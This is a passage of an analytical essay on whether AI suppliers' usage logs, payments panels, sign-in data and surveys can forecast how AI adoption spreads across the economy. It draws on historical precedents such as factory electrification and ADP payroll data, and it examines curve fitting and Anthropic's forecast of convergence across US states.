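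### What the histories imply for usage logs

These histories support part of the case for logs. If breadth comes first and is little help in predicting when the gains will arrive, a forecaster needs data on depth, and logs have plenty. A supplier also knows when each customer started, which Comin and Hobijn had to infer from the shape of a curve.

Nobody collected the most useful data on factory electrification. Devine found no comprehensive record of how many factories used line shafts, group drive or unit drive. The evidence that unit drive took over after the war is indirect. It comes from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools, the growth of the utilities and the shrinking size of the average motor. A forecaster in 1919 could have learned much more from an annual count of motors by the number of machines each one drove than from total horsepower.

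Usage logs can roughly indicate how many firms have reorganized their work around AI. A firm whose staff use a chatbot to polish emails is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old drive shafts. A firm whose software automatically sends every incoming invoice to a model has probably changed the way it works. AI suppliers can distinguish these customers by the type of account, the share of requests that come from software, and the length and variety of the tasks. They can't see whether the second firm also reassigned the people who used to handle the invoices, which is closer to the change that mattered in factories.

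An electric utility's sales ledger was the usage log of its day, but it would also have misled anyone who took it for the whole economy, because it left out the electricity that factories generated themselves. Goldschlag lists two figures for electric power in American factories in 1929, 78% and 53%. The series compiled by Atack and Bateman in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment* shows that the difference mostly reflects who generated the electricity. The lower figure counts only motors that ran on purchased power.

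| Year | Motors on purchased power (thousand horsepower) | All motors (thousand horsepower) | Purchased power's share of motors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1909 | 1,669 | 4,582 | 36% |
| 1919 | 8,965 | 15,612 | 57% |
| 1929 | 21,794 | 33,844 | 64% |

Motors on purchased power grew 13-fold in twenty years, while all motors grew about sevenfold. Many factories were switching from their own generators to utilities, so part of the growth in the utilities' sales was only a change of supplier. Similarly, the usage recorded in an AI supplier's logs can rise when a customer moves from a competitor or from a system it runs itself.

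Total horsepower was hard to interpret too. Unit drive often needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive for the same machines, because each motor had to be big enough for its own machine's heaviest load. In the 1920s, power capacity grew by 47% while the capital stock grew by 8%. Much of the extra capacity stood idle at any given moment, but its growth was a sign that manufacturers were rebuilding their factories. Similarly, the rise in tokens since firms began using agents may overstate how much more work AI is doing but still mark a change in how people use it.

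### Whether AI will be faster

One objection to these comparisons is that adopting AI doesn't require new equipment. A manufacturer switching to electricity had to buy motors and often a new building, and an office in 1981 had to buy each computer. People can use generative AI on the computers, phones and networks they already have, and can try it for free.

Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the AI questions in the Real-Time Population Survey, compared how fast generative AI, the internet and the personal computer spread. Nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the PC about 20% three years after IBM introduced its first one. At work, AI at first spread only about as fast as the PC, but it has since spread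 faster. Three years after ChatGPT's release, 41% of workers used AI for their jobs, compared with the 24.6% who used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM's PC. By May 2026, 62% of Americans used generative AI for work or in their personal lives, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

A newer argument concerns depth of use. If advanced use of the internet was rare because adapting it to each business took scarce specialists, an AI agent that can write and test software could do some of the adapting itself. No earlier technology could help install itself in this way; an electric motor, for example, couldn't redesign the factory around it. The fastest example so far is OpenAI, where legal and recruiting staff, among others, moved most of their AI use to agents within about a month. Mansfield's quickest railroads needed years for a comparable change, but they had to buy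 their locomotives, whereas OpenAI builds its own agents.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, answered the claims about speed in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They note that most of the 40% used AI only occasionally, so it assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The comparison with the PC counts someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as someone who spent all day at an expensive machine bought by their employer. Measured in hours, they write, AI may well have spread more slowly than the PC did. They expect its effects to take decades because the speed at which people and organisations can change sets a limit, whatever the technology can do, and change is slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

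Later figures partly support them. Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that workers spent 5.7% of their working hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. That share is roughly comparable to the 1899 figure in the table of factory motors. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, only about a quarter of people who use generative AI use it every day, or roughly 15% of Americans. Executives surveyed between May and July 2026 didn't expect wider adoption to make up for this light use, since on balance only 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some within three years.

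The objection holds for breadth. Generative AI has reached a majority of Americans in under four years, and the histories of motors and PCs are poor guides to how many people will try it. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this is weak evidence of how deeply people use it. The internet of 2000 is a good precedent, since it was also cheap to try and most firms adopted only the cheap uses.

Their measure, hours of use, is getting weaker, though. Hours were a fair way to count AI use when a person had to sit in front of a chatbot, but an engineer who gives an agent a day's work in one message spends almost no time using AI. The August 2025 estimate also predates most of the shift to agents. Depth of use is probably growing faster than hours, at least among programmers, while most office workers are still closer to the 1899 end of the table.

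Only some causes of the earlier delays apply to AI. Waiting for cheap power explains a good part of electricity's lag if Fiszbein and colleagues are right, but most firms today face no close equivalent. They still have to fit the technology to their business, and agents should shorten that work, though nobody has yet measured by how much. Managers still have to decide who checks the AI's work, who is liable for its mistakes and which jobs to redesign, and nothing in the evidence suggests they will decide much faster than they did in the 1990s.

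That makes computers a better guide than electricity to when the gains will come. On Brynjolfsson and Hitt's evidence, much of the return took five to seven years to appear, so a company that started rebuilding its work around agents in 2026 would see most of its gains by about 2031 to 2033, or sooner if the agents do much of the integration. The count should start when the rebuilding begins, rather than when the company bought its first chatbot licences.

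## Whether one supplier's logs can stand for the economy

Forecasters would like to count the companies across the economy that have rebuilt their work around AI. Suppliers' logs contain evidence of this change, but each supplier records only its own customers. Anyone who forecasts from one supplier's logs has to assume that those customers behave like other companies, or that some adjustment can correct for the difference.

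Suppose an insurer's claims department uses ChatGPT Enterprise, its programmers use Claude Code, and its underwriters use the Copilot assistant in Excel. The fraud team runs an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on the company's own servers, and a few salespeople paste client emails into personal chatbot accounts. OpenAI's enterprise logs would cover only the claims department. If OpenAI's classifier labelled the claims letters as "editing", the record of that department's work would also be wrong. The logs would contain nothing about another insurer that doesn't buy from OpenAI.

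The four gaps in this example cause different errors. Leaving out firms that aren't customers skews estimates for the economy toward firms that buy early. Leaving out rival suppliers and personal accounts makes a change in market share look like a change in adoption. Use of AI that is built into other software, or that firms run themselves, can grow without appearing in the logs. Mislabelled messages distort estimates of what people use AI for, even when the number of messages is right.

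### Firms and workers outside the customer base

*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) compares the users of AI products with the American workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US jobs but generated 32% of the conversations in Anthropic's chat product and 52% of its business traffic. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but generated 0.7% of conversations. Anthropic infers occupations from what users ask, so mislabelling accounts for some of the difference, though probably not most of it.

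Spending is concentrated too. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that handles other firms' spending and where he is lead economist. He finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. Most of that 1% are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. In October 2026, the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median paying firm spent $16.32. A supplier's token total therefore mostly reflects the usage of a small group of unusual firms, and it can jump even when the typical customer's usage hasn't changed.

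Some workers also use AI for much of their work while others in the same job hardly use it. In the August 2026 version of *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and colleagues found that a worker's detailed occupation explained less than 20% of the variation in who used AI at work. The task explained only about 11% of the variation in whether a worker used AI for it, rising to 44% when they also accounted for each person's general tendency to use AI. A supplier's logs contain only the people who use AI, so they miss the others in the same job.

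### Customers who also pay a rival

To see how far one supplier's logs can mislead, a forecaster needs to know what the same firms buy from every supplier. The Ramp AI Index comes close to providing this. Ramp processes card payments and bills for more than 85,000 American businesses, and its software reads the merchant's name and the line items on each receipt. The index counts a business as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product, so it misses free tools, personal accounts and anything a firm buys outside Ramp. It also counts subscriptions that staff rarely use, as Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*.

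In September 2026, 55.9% of Ramp's customers paid for AI, more than twice the Census Bureau's rate of about 25% for all firms that autumn. Ramp's customers are not representative of all firms, so Ramp's index is a poor guide to the national adoption rate. It is more useful for comparing suppliers, because each month's rates all cover the same firms. The table shows the share of Ramp's customers that paid each supplier.

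| Month | Any AI supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 46.6% | 36.8% | 16.7% |
| January 2026 | 46.8% | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| April 2026 | 50.6% | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| October 2026 | 56.8% | 40.6% | 44.8% |

From December to April, the share of firms paying for any AI rose by four points, while OpenAI's share fell by an eighth and Anthropic's doubled. A forecaster with only OpenAI's customer list would have concluded that businesses were starting to give up on AI, and one with only Anthropic's would have expected every firm to be using it before the end of the year. OpenAI's token total would have overstated the spread of AI, because use per customer accelerated that winter in all its enterprise cohorts. OpenAI's share had passed its December level by October, so extending the decline would have been a mistake even in a forecast of OpenAI's own sales.

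In January, 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and about 4% of each company's customers cancelled every month, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. Ramp concluded that firms were adding a second supplier, not switching. That conclusion may not have held for long. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that OpenAI's adoption fell by 2.9 points in April alone, a loss of 8% of its customers. Cancellations of 4% a month can't produce a net loss of 8%, so either the cancellation rate had at least doubled or the businesses joining Ramp had become less likely to use OpenAI.

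Adding the suppliers' logs together doesn't solve the problem, because the total would count some firms twice and miss others. In October, 40.6% of Ramp's customers paid OpenAI and 44.8% paid Anthropic. These shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of firms paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both, which is half of all paying firms. The two companies would have to match accounts to avoid counting these firms twice. In January, 16% of firms paid both, so about 39% paid at least one of the two, while 47% paid for some AI. About one paying firm in six therefore bought from neither.

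Okta, whose software signs employees in to their work applications, has a separate panel of more than 20,000 organisations. In that panel, Anthropic overtook OpenAI by number of organisations with accounts in March 2026 and by monthly users in April. It also overtook OpenAI in Ramp's payments data in April. Okta and Ramp use different records from largely different customers, so the change of leader was probably real. Most organisations in Okta's panel use more than one AI platform, although Okta raises that share by counting Microsoft 365 and GitHub as AI products.

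### AI inside other software

Payment and sign-in data both miss some use of the AI built into products firms already have. In December 2025 only 4.3% of Ramp's customers paid Google for AI, but Google includes its Gemini assistant in its office software, so Ramp thinks it undercounts Gemini's users. Okta found that Microsoft 365 had more than twice as many business accounts as Anthropic in June 2026 and more than ten times as many monthly users. A sign-in doesn't show that the person used the AI features, so Okta's figures measure how many people embedded AI could reach. If even a fifth of Microsoft 365's users use those features regularly, they outnumber Claude's users in the panel two to one.

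Surveys also have trouble with embedded AI, because people may not know they are using it. When the Census Bureau tested its questions, some respondents first said that their business didn't use AI, but further discussion showed that it did, in some cases through tools built into their software. Bick and colleagues treat their survey estimates as a lower bound for the same reason.

Firms that build their own systems can use AI heavily and still be missing from the logs. Appel and colleagues studied only traffic that came to Anthropic directly, so a bank that reaches Claude through a cloud provider would not appear. Okta also leaves out models that firms reach through cloud platforms.

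Software companies that embed AI increasingly have their own usage records, because those that charge by usage have to measure it. Products that charge by usage account for 36% of spending on embedded AI, up from 24% a year earlier, according to TechInformed's report on Ramp's figures. A forecaster would need data from many such vendors to close the gap, and most of them have less reason than OpenAI or Anthropic to employ economists who publish it.

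### Messages with the wrong label

Bick and colleagues also tested whether logs correctly describe the work people do with AI by comparing their survey with published data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. All four sources can divide AI use among the same 332 work activities from the O*NET database, so each gives 332 shares that add up to 100%. If the sources agreed perfectly, every correlation in the table would be 1.

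| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of workers | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| OpenAI | | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Anthropic | | | 0.08 |

All six figures are below 0.4, and the three suppliers' logs agree with one another only slightly more closely than they agree with the survey. The logs agree more closely on how activities rank than on how large each one is, with rank correlations between 0.62 and 0.69 among the suppliers.

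Much of the disagreement comes from a few very general activities. OpenAI's classifier put 15.1% of messages under "Edit written materials or documents", but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations that O*NET lists as doing this. Many more people edit, but O*NET counts their editing as part of a larger activity, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document. Similarly, when an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyse data for a paper, O*NET would class the work as researching a topic in their field. A classifier that sees only the message is likely to label it "analyse data", an activity that O*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

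These general labels cover messages from many kinds of work. The ten largest activities account for 46% to 61% of use in the three suppliers' data and 22% in the survey. In each supplier's comparison with the survey, a single activity accounts for at least half of the total squared difference. Using nine categories instead of 332 raises the correlation between OpenAI's and Anthropic's data to 0.94, but Microsoft's data still barely correlate with Anthropic's.

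Some of the disagreement must come from differences in users and dates. The OpenAI and Anthropic data leave out employer accounts. Anthropic's data date from early 2025, and Yin and Ogut date Microsoft's to September 2024, while the survey ran from August 2025 to May 2026. Enterprise logs could also avoid much of the labelling problem, because OpenAI has job titles for some of its business users and could give them to the classifier.

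Still, the result undermines a forecast Counts and colleagues made from the logs, that Copilot use would move towards the mix of work people do. Part of the gap between the two may exist only because O*NET and the classifier describe the same work differently, and more use of Copilot wouldn't close that part.

Even with perfect labels, an activity's share of messages would not be its adoption rate. Bick and colleagues show that the number of messages about a task is the product of three things: how common the task is, what share of workers use AI for it, and how many messages each use takes. Suppose customer letters make up 10% of all work, 20% of the people who write them use AI, and each letter takes one message. Market research makes up 2% of work, 50% of the people who do it use AI, and each piece takes four messages. Market research then produces twice as many messages as customer letters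 (0.02 × 0.5 × 4 against 0.1 × 0.2 × 1), even though AI helps with twice as much letter-writing as market research. The logs contain only the product of the three numbers. A forecaster who wants to know how many letter-writers have yet to adopt AI needs the share who already use it, which has to come from a survey.

Exposure scores don't reliably predict which occupations adopt AI. The scores that Bick and colleagues tested explained 5% to 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations, apart from a 2018 score for machine learning in general, which explained less than 1%. The largest errors were in clerical work. Based on their exposure, 54% of receptionists and information clerks were predicted to be using AI, but only 7.6% were. Bick and colleagues suggest that rigid procedures, confidential data and limited technical skills hold these workers back.

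### When the product changes

Suppliers keep changing their products, and each change can alter the logs even when customers' work stays the same. Coding agents are the clearest case, because they split one job into many separately labelled calls. By early 2026 coding's share of Anthropic's API traffic had grown, yet Anthropic found the traffic hardly more concentrated in a few tasks than before. A forecaster could easily mistake this spread across tasks for businesses finding a wide range of new uses.

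New products also attract different users. Yin and Ogut followed Anthropic's data over fourteen months that included the launch of Claude Code. The share of conversations on computer and mathematical work rose from 28% to 36% and then fell to 32%, and 42% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking. Yin and Ogut think a change in who was using Claude explains these shifts better than improvements in the model do. If they are right, a comparison of two dates would reflect changes in Claude's user base as much as the spread of AI.

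New models have a similar effect. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) summarises a study of business customers between April and November, when OpenAI released three families of models. Requests per user grew 3.5-fold for the most advanced models and 1.4-fold overall. Most of the 3.5-fold growth therefore came from people switching to newer models for requests they would have made anyway. Reasoning models write far more tokens per request, so this switch also raises the token count.

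When prices fall, token use grows faster than spending. Among businesses that track their token bills through Ramp, token use rose 37% in the four weeks to 23 October 2026, while spending rose 9%. A forecaster could see a boom or a slowdown in that period, depending on whether the supplier published token counts or spending.

Weekly usage patterns offer one check on how much of the growth comes from agents running unattended. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, with Kharazian, 2026) reports that businesses' token use stays steady from Monday to Friday and falls sharply at weekends, as their card spending does. Agents working around the clock would have flattened that pattern. The finding suggests that people still start most of the work, but it doesn't show how many tokens each instruction uses, which is what coding agents have changed most in the logs.

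### Reweighting

Statisticians usually correct a sample with the wrong mix of firms by weighting each firm so that the sample matches the mix in the economy.

Suppose an economy has 900 small firms and 100 large ones, and a payments company has 100 of each as customers. Among these customers, 30 of the small firms and 60 of the large ones use AI, so the raw adoption rate is 45%. Each small customer represents nine small firms in the economy, and each large customer represents one large firm. Weighting the customers accordingly gives 9 × 30 + 1 × 60 = 330 AI users among the 1,000 firms, or 33%.

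This works if the payments company's small customers are like other small firms. Suppose instead that a fifth of the economy's small firms are keen on new technology, and that 40% of those use AI, compared with 10% of the rest. The true rate among small firms would be 16%, but the payments company would have found 30% if two thirds of its small customers were keen on new technology.

| Estimate | Small firms | Large firms | All firms |
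| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw customer data | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Reweighted by size | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| True rate | 16% | 60% | 20% |

Reweighting removes about half of the error. The rest comes from a difference that no business register records, and signing up more customers of the same kind would not reduce this remaining error. The forecaster also cannot subtract 13 points every year, because the gap can change. If adoption rose from 40% to 44% among the keen small firms and from 10% to 20% among the others, the true rate for the economy would rise by 8 points and the reweighted estimate by only 5.

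Ramp's data have the same limit. Ramp acknowledges that its customers are larger, faster-growing and more open to new technology than the average business, and it publishes adoption rates by size and industry so that researchers can apply their own weights. In September 2026 the rates were 50.0% for small businesses, 62.5% for medium-sized ones and 65.7% for large ones. Any weighted average of these rates is at least 50%, so the mix of sizes explains at most 6 points of the 31-point gap between Ramp's overall rate and the Census Bureau's.

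Industry matters more to AI use than firm size does, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). But even Ramp's lowest reported industry rate, 33% for hotels and restaurants, was above the Census rate for the whole economy. Most of the gap must come from differences between Ramp's customers and similar firms elsewhere, or from the fact that the Census asks firms about use while Ramp observes payments.

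Another payments panel helps separate those two explanations. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) tracks 4.6 million small firms that bank with Chase. Only 12% of them paid for generative AI at any time in 2025. Including the other kinds of AI service the bank identified, the share is at most 21%, which assumes no firm bought more than one kind. By comparison, 47% of Ramp's customers paid for AI in December alone. Both companies observe payments, so survey wording can't explain the gap. Chase's panel includes businesses without employees, which buy less AI, but that seems unlikely to explain all of such a large gap. Most of it probably comes from which firms become Ramp customers.

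Unlike a supplier's logs, Chase's panel also includes many firms that buy no AI, so the bank can measure how quickly each year's new businesses start paying for it. Of the firms that appeared in 2023, 10% had paid for AI after 23 months, and the 2025 group reached that share in six months. An AI supplier can reweight its customers to estimate how much a typical adopter uses, but reweighting can't show how many firms haven't adopted.

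Yin and Ogut's results are a reason for caution about using suppliers' logs unadjusted. They tested whether employment had changed more in occupations with high AI exposure, measuring exposure in ten ways that differed mainly in which supplier's conversations they used. The estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9. It was negative with Anthropic's chat data and positive but not statistically significant with its business data. When they reweighted occupations to match the workforce, the estimate based on Anthropic's data shrank by 93% and the one based on Microsoft's by 42%.

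The reweighted ranking may also be wrong, because reweighting doesn't correct mistaken assumptions about how much workers in each occupation use AI. The most exposed occupations included statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries before reweighting, and were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers afterwards. But Bick and colleagues found that only 30% of customer service representatives used AI at work, half the rate that their exposure predicted.

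### The payroll precedent

Ramp points to the payroll company ADP as an example of private data that became a useful complement to official statistics. ADP handles payroll for about a fifth of American private-sector workers, so it can see hiring and layoffs before the government reports them. Because its customers aren't a random sample of employers, economists at the Federal Reserve reweighted its records by industry and employer size to match the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, an official count that covers nearly every employer but comes out months later.

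Tomaz Cajner and four colleagues at the Fed reported in *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources* (2019) that the best estimate of true job growth gave roughly equal weight to the adjusted ADP series and the government's monthly survey. The ADP series also helped to predict later official figures. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, gave an example in a speech that October. Initial official figures showed a loss of about 750,000 jobs in the first eight months of 2008, later revised to 1.5 million. The Fed's ADP measure would have been much closer to the revised number.

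ADP's monthly report, which used a different method, was less reliable. For January 2022, ADP first announced a loss of about 300,000 private jobs, and two days later the government reported that total employment had risen by 467,000. ADP withdrew that version of the report within months and replaced it with one based more directly on its payroll records. The Fed's series and the failed report used the same raw data, so the quality of the adjustment mattered a great deal.

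AI suppliers would find this harder to copy. ADP and the government define a payroll employee in much the same way, and the official count eventually shows how far off an estimate was. No one takes a census of AI use. A forecaster could adjust a supplier's customer numbers to BTOS, itself a survey that most firms don't answer, but no comparable official figure exists for tokens or tasks. The Fed economists could also avoid errors from employers joining or leaving ADP by measuring growth only among employers that stayed, which works because few employers split their payroll between two processors. But at least half of the firms that buy AI through Ramp pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, and they can move most of their work from one to the other without closing an account.

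## Whether early usage curves predict later adoption

Even if one supplier's customers were a perfect sample of the economy, its logs would cover only the first few years of adoption. Forecasting later years requires extending the curve, and very different curves can fit the same early data.

If 5% of firms use a technology this year and 10% use it next year, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 30% of firms passes through both points, and so does one with a ceiling of 100%.

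| Year | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 33% | 23% |
| 4 | 51% | 27% |
| 5 | 69% | 29% |

In year 2 the curves are about two percentage points apart, not much more than the noise between one BTOS survey and the next, but by year 5 one forecast is more than twice the other. Fast early growth isn't evidence for the higher curve, because the curve with the lower ceiling needs a higher growth rate to pass through the same two points (k is 0.92 a year, against 0.75).

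To measure how much noise distorts the estimated ceiling, Wagenvoort generated artificial S-curves with a known ceiling, added random noise, and fit a logistic curve to the early part of each, 10,000 times for each stage of diffusion. When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate was 0.4 times the true ceiling, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.2 to 0.55 times. For a technology that will eventually reach 60% of firms, the median forecast made at 3% adoption would therefore be a ceiling of 24%. The error shrank slowly and persisted until the data covered 30% to 40% of the climb. Estimates of adoption speed were about right throughout.

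The median estimate from nonlinear least squares, a more common fitting method, was closer, at 0.7 times the true ceiling. But the middle half of its estimates ranged from a fifth of the true ceiling to twenty times it, so any single forecast was nearly useless. Real data are also usually noisier than these simulations. Wagenvoort also fitted yearly figures for electric cars' share of new sales, which had about four times as much noise.

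Wagenvoort proposes simulating curves with the same speed and noise as the real data, measuring how much the fits understate the ceiling, and scaling up the estimated ceiling accordingly. In the simulations, this centred the estimates on the true value, though the middle half still ranged from 0.6 to 1.25 times that value. The correction works only if the forecaster knows what kind of noise the data contain, which nobody yet knows for AI.

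### What backtests on older technologies found

Early forecasts can do better than these simulations suggest if they use data on other technologies. In August 2026, Wagenvoort and colleagues reported that their forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when they started from 5% diffusion and looked decades ahead. Their curve resembles the logistic but slows down sooner. At half the ceiling, its proportional growth rate is 37% of the initial rate, compared with 50% for a logistic curve. Each forecast also starts from the range of speeds and noise levels found in past technologies and is updated with the new technology's own data, so a few unusual early observations can't change it very much.

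This is the best evidence that early curves help predict later ones, but it is difficult to apply to AI for several reasons. The first is that "5% diffusion" means 5% of the final ceiling, and the researchers could locate that point only because the technologies in their database had already matured. About 25% of American firms use AI, which could be a quarter of the eventual ceiling or more than half of it.

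Forecasting to within a factor of two is also less impressive for a share than for a quantity. If a forecast says 40% of firms will use AI, a factor of two allows anything from 20% to 80%, and 20% is below today's rate. For electricity generation or token use, which can grow a thousandfold, a forecast that is within a factor of two many years ahead is very good.

The choice of technologies probably also makes the results look better than they should. In the earlier version of the study in Wagenvoort's thesis, the database includes only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their ceiling, so it leaves out those that stalled early or failed. A forecaster in 2026 can't yet know whether AI, or a particular AI product, will stall early or fail. Only 68 of the 120 technologies had enough data for a forecast from 5%. The researchers also took their starting assumptions about speed and noise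 from the full database, including the technologies they used to test the method. They acknowledge this and say they tested out of sample as far as they could.

Their solar power forecast shows how wide the range can be for a technology that is still growing almost exponentially. They expect solar to supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, a sixteenfold range that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. In the thesis version, solar's current output was between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual level. Token use is also still growing almost exponentially, so its eventual level is similarly hard to forecast.

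S-curves did less well in an older comparison. *Beyond S-curves* (Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues, 2022) forecast the number of research papers in various technical fields. S-curves were about as accurate as ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends a series from its own recent values, but for a minority of emerging technologies their percentage error was about a hundred times larger. Paper counts measure research, not adoption, so the size of the error may not carry over. Still, the largest errors were for emerging technologies, where forecasts are most useful.

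Tankwa sorts the common mistakes in reading S-curves under six headings: level, stage, object, purpose, interpretation and horizon. The ceiling example is a problem of stage, and Tankwa thinks overconfident curve fitting is especially likely for technologies in their formative phase. Tankwa also warns that levels, logarithms and growth rates give different impressions of speed. On the 100% curve in the table above, adoption rises by 5 percentage points in the first year and 9 in the second, while its growth rate falls from 100% to 90%. An article about AI adoption could therefore correctly describe it as either accelerating or slowing down.

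Depth of use may not follow an S-curve. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, covers about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and finds that technologies don't follow a logistic path when measured by how intensively people use them. This is another reason not to fit an S-curve to tokens per employee.

### Anthropic's forecast for the US states

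Anthropic made the clearest forecast so far from AI usage logs. It predicts how soon use will even out across the US states, which avoids the problem of estimating how high use will go.

The forecast uses an index, the AUI, which is a state's share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population. A state with an index of 2 uses Claude twice as much as its population would predict. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic assumed that every state drifts towards an index of 1, and estimated the speed with this equation:

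ln AUI(s, t) = α + β × ln AUI(s, t−1) + ε(s, t)

In this equation, s is the state, t is the quarter, α is a constant that turned out to be close to zero, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. An AUI of 1 is average and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so ln AUI measures how far a state is from the average. β is the fraction of that distance left after three months. A state that starts with an AUI of 2 will be at about 1.28 a year later if β is 0.77, and at 1.95 if β is 0.99.

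Anthropic compared each state's index in August 2025 with its index in November and got a β of 0.77. The table converts this β and the others in the report into times.

| Estimate | β per quarter | Time to close half the gap | Time to close 90% of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark from earlier technologies | 0.99 | 17 years | 57 years |
| Simple regression | 0.77 | 8 months | 2.2 years |
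| Corrected for noise, states weighted by population | 0.86 | 14 months | 3.8 years |
| Corrected for noise, states unweighted | 0.89 | 18 months | 4.9 years |

Anthropic forecast from these figures that the states would reach equal use per head in 2 to 5 years, about ten times faster than important technologies of the twentieth century spread. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the historical figure of about fifty years, taken from Kalanyi and colleagues, is the time it took for hiring in jobs related to a new technology to spread across the country. People can start using a chatbot long before local employers advertise for specialists in it.

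The noise correction matters because random error makes states appear to converge. Suppose a state always uses Claude as much as the average, but the August sample happens to put it at 1.3 times the average. The November sample will probably put it closer to 1, and the regression will count the drop as convergence. States whose August estimates are too low will likewise seem to catch up. If the true β were 0.99 and random error made up 22% of the variation between states in August, the simple regression would give 0.99 × 0.78, or about 0.77. Sampling noise could therefore produce Anthropic's first estimate even if states were barely converging.

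To remove the noise, Anthropic used only the part of each state's August index that it could predict from the state's mix of jobs, which comes from other data and so isn't affected by an unlucky sample of conversations. The estimated β rose to 0.86 or 0.89, but these estimates are less precise. The 0.89 is statistically distinguishable from 1 only at the lenient 10% level. The weighted estimate, 0.86, isn't distinguishable from 1 even at that level, so by that estimate the states might not be converging at all.

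I doubt the correction goes far enough. It accounts for sampling error but not for product changes, such as the shift of coding from the Claude.ai chat service to Claude Code over this period. States with many programmers started with the highest use. If their programmers did more of their work in Claude Code, these states would have moved towards the average on Claude.ai even if their total use of AI hadn't changed. Because the correction relies on each state's mix of jobs, it would count this as convergence too.

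The first test came ten weeks later. Using data from February 2026, Anthropic found that the states were still converging, but more slowly, and changed the forecast to 5 to 9 years. According to a footnote, the model gives 5 years with weights and 9 years without. If the forecast is still for closing 90% of the gap, these times imply β values of about 0.89 and 0.94. The old and new ranges overlap only at 5 years. Each range gives the spread between ways of running the model and leaves out most of the uncertainty within each run, so neither is a confidence interval.

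The new sample was also unusual because it covered one week in February that coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users. Three samples are too few to tell whether convergence had slowed, the first estimate of its speed was too high, or that week was atypical. Anthropic's June 2026 report gives no new estimate in its main text, although its daily samples of conversations would allow monthly updates to the forecast.

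The forecast also describes mostly individuals rather than firms, because it uses conversations from Claude.ai's Free, Pro and Max plans. Only 46% of conversations in November were for work. Equal use per head across states could mean that use is high everywhere or low everywhere. The pattern did not hold outside the United States. Between November and February, the 20 countries with the highest use per head increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48%.

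### Firms' plans and Ramp's flat months

The six-month plans that firms report in BTOS provide a simple forecast to compare with forecasts based on logs. Allen checked one such forecast. At the beginning of 2025, about 7% of firms were using AI and about 9% planned to be using it within six months. By the end of June, about 9% were using it. A forecast of no change would have been too low by about two points.

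For the first half of 2026, firms' plans implied an adoption rate of just over 20%, and firms in the Census supplement expected 22% within six months. The measured rate was 19.1% in late March and 24.6% in early October. Linear interpolation between those dates gives about 22% at the end of June, almost exactly what firms in the supplement expected.

This is a good record, but it covers only short horizons and a period of fairly steady growth. The total can also be right when many individual answers are wrong, because firms that drop their plans cancel out firms that adopt without having planned to. BTOS surveys the same businesses repeatedly during the year, so the Census Bureau could compare each firm's plan with what it later did. This would be difficult for plans made in the summer of 2025, because the survey question changed that November, and with it the definition of AI use.

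The surveys did well, but short trends in payments data were a poor guide to later adoption. According to Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*, the share of its customers paying for AI had stalled at 45% in November 2025. The share had slipped slightly in finance and technology, the industries expected to lead, and OpenAI's share had fallen to 34.8%. An S-curve fitted that month would probably have put the ceiling not far above 45%.

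Eleven months later the share was 56.8%. Ramp's Kharazian had declined to call the pause the end of the boom. He expected another rise if models improved, or if early adopters worked out the best uses and other firms copied them. He considered the second more likely because adoption was still growing in retail, construction and manufacturing. His forecast, which relied on judgement about causes, turned out to be better than the curve. Some of the small monthly changes may come from Ramp's occasional revisions to its method (the November release also changed how it counted use of Google's models).

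Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 soon after the pause, in late November 2025, and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shortly before Ramp's adoption rate began to climb quickly. The timing fits Kharazian's first explanation, but firms were also learning from one another over the same months, and the adoption rate alone can't show how much each contributed.

### Learning or new models

The same uncertainty applies to depth of use. A firm may use AI more over time because its staff learn what it is good for, or because the models improve. The distinction affects the forecast because staff should keep learning between releases, while the effect of a new model may fade, as Kharazian thought it had in 2025.

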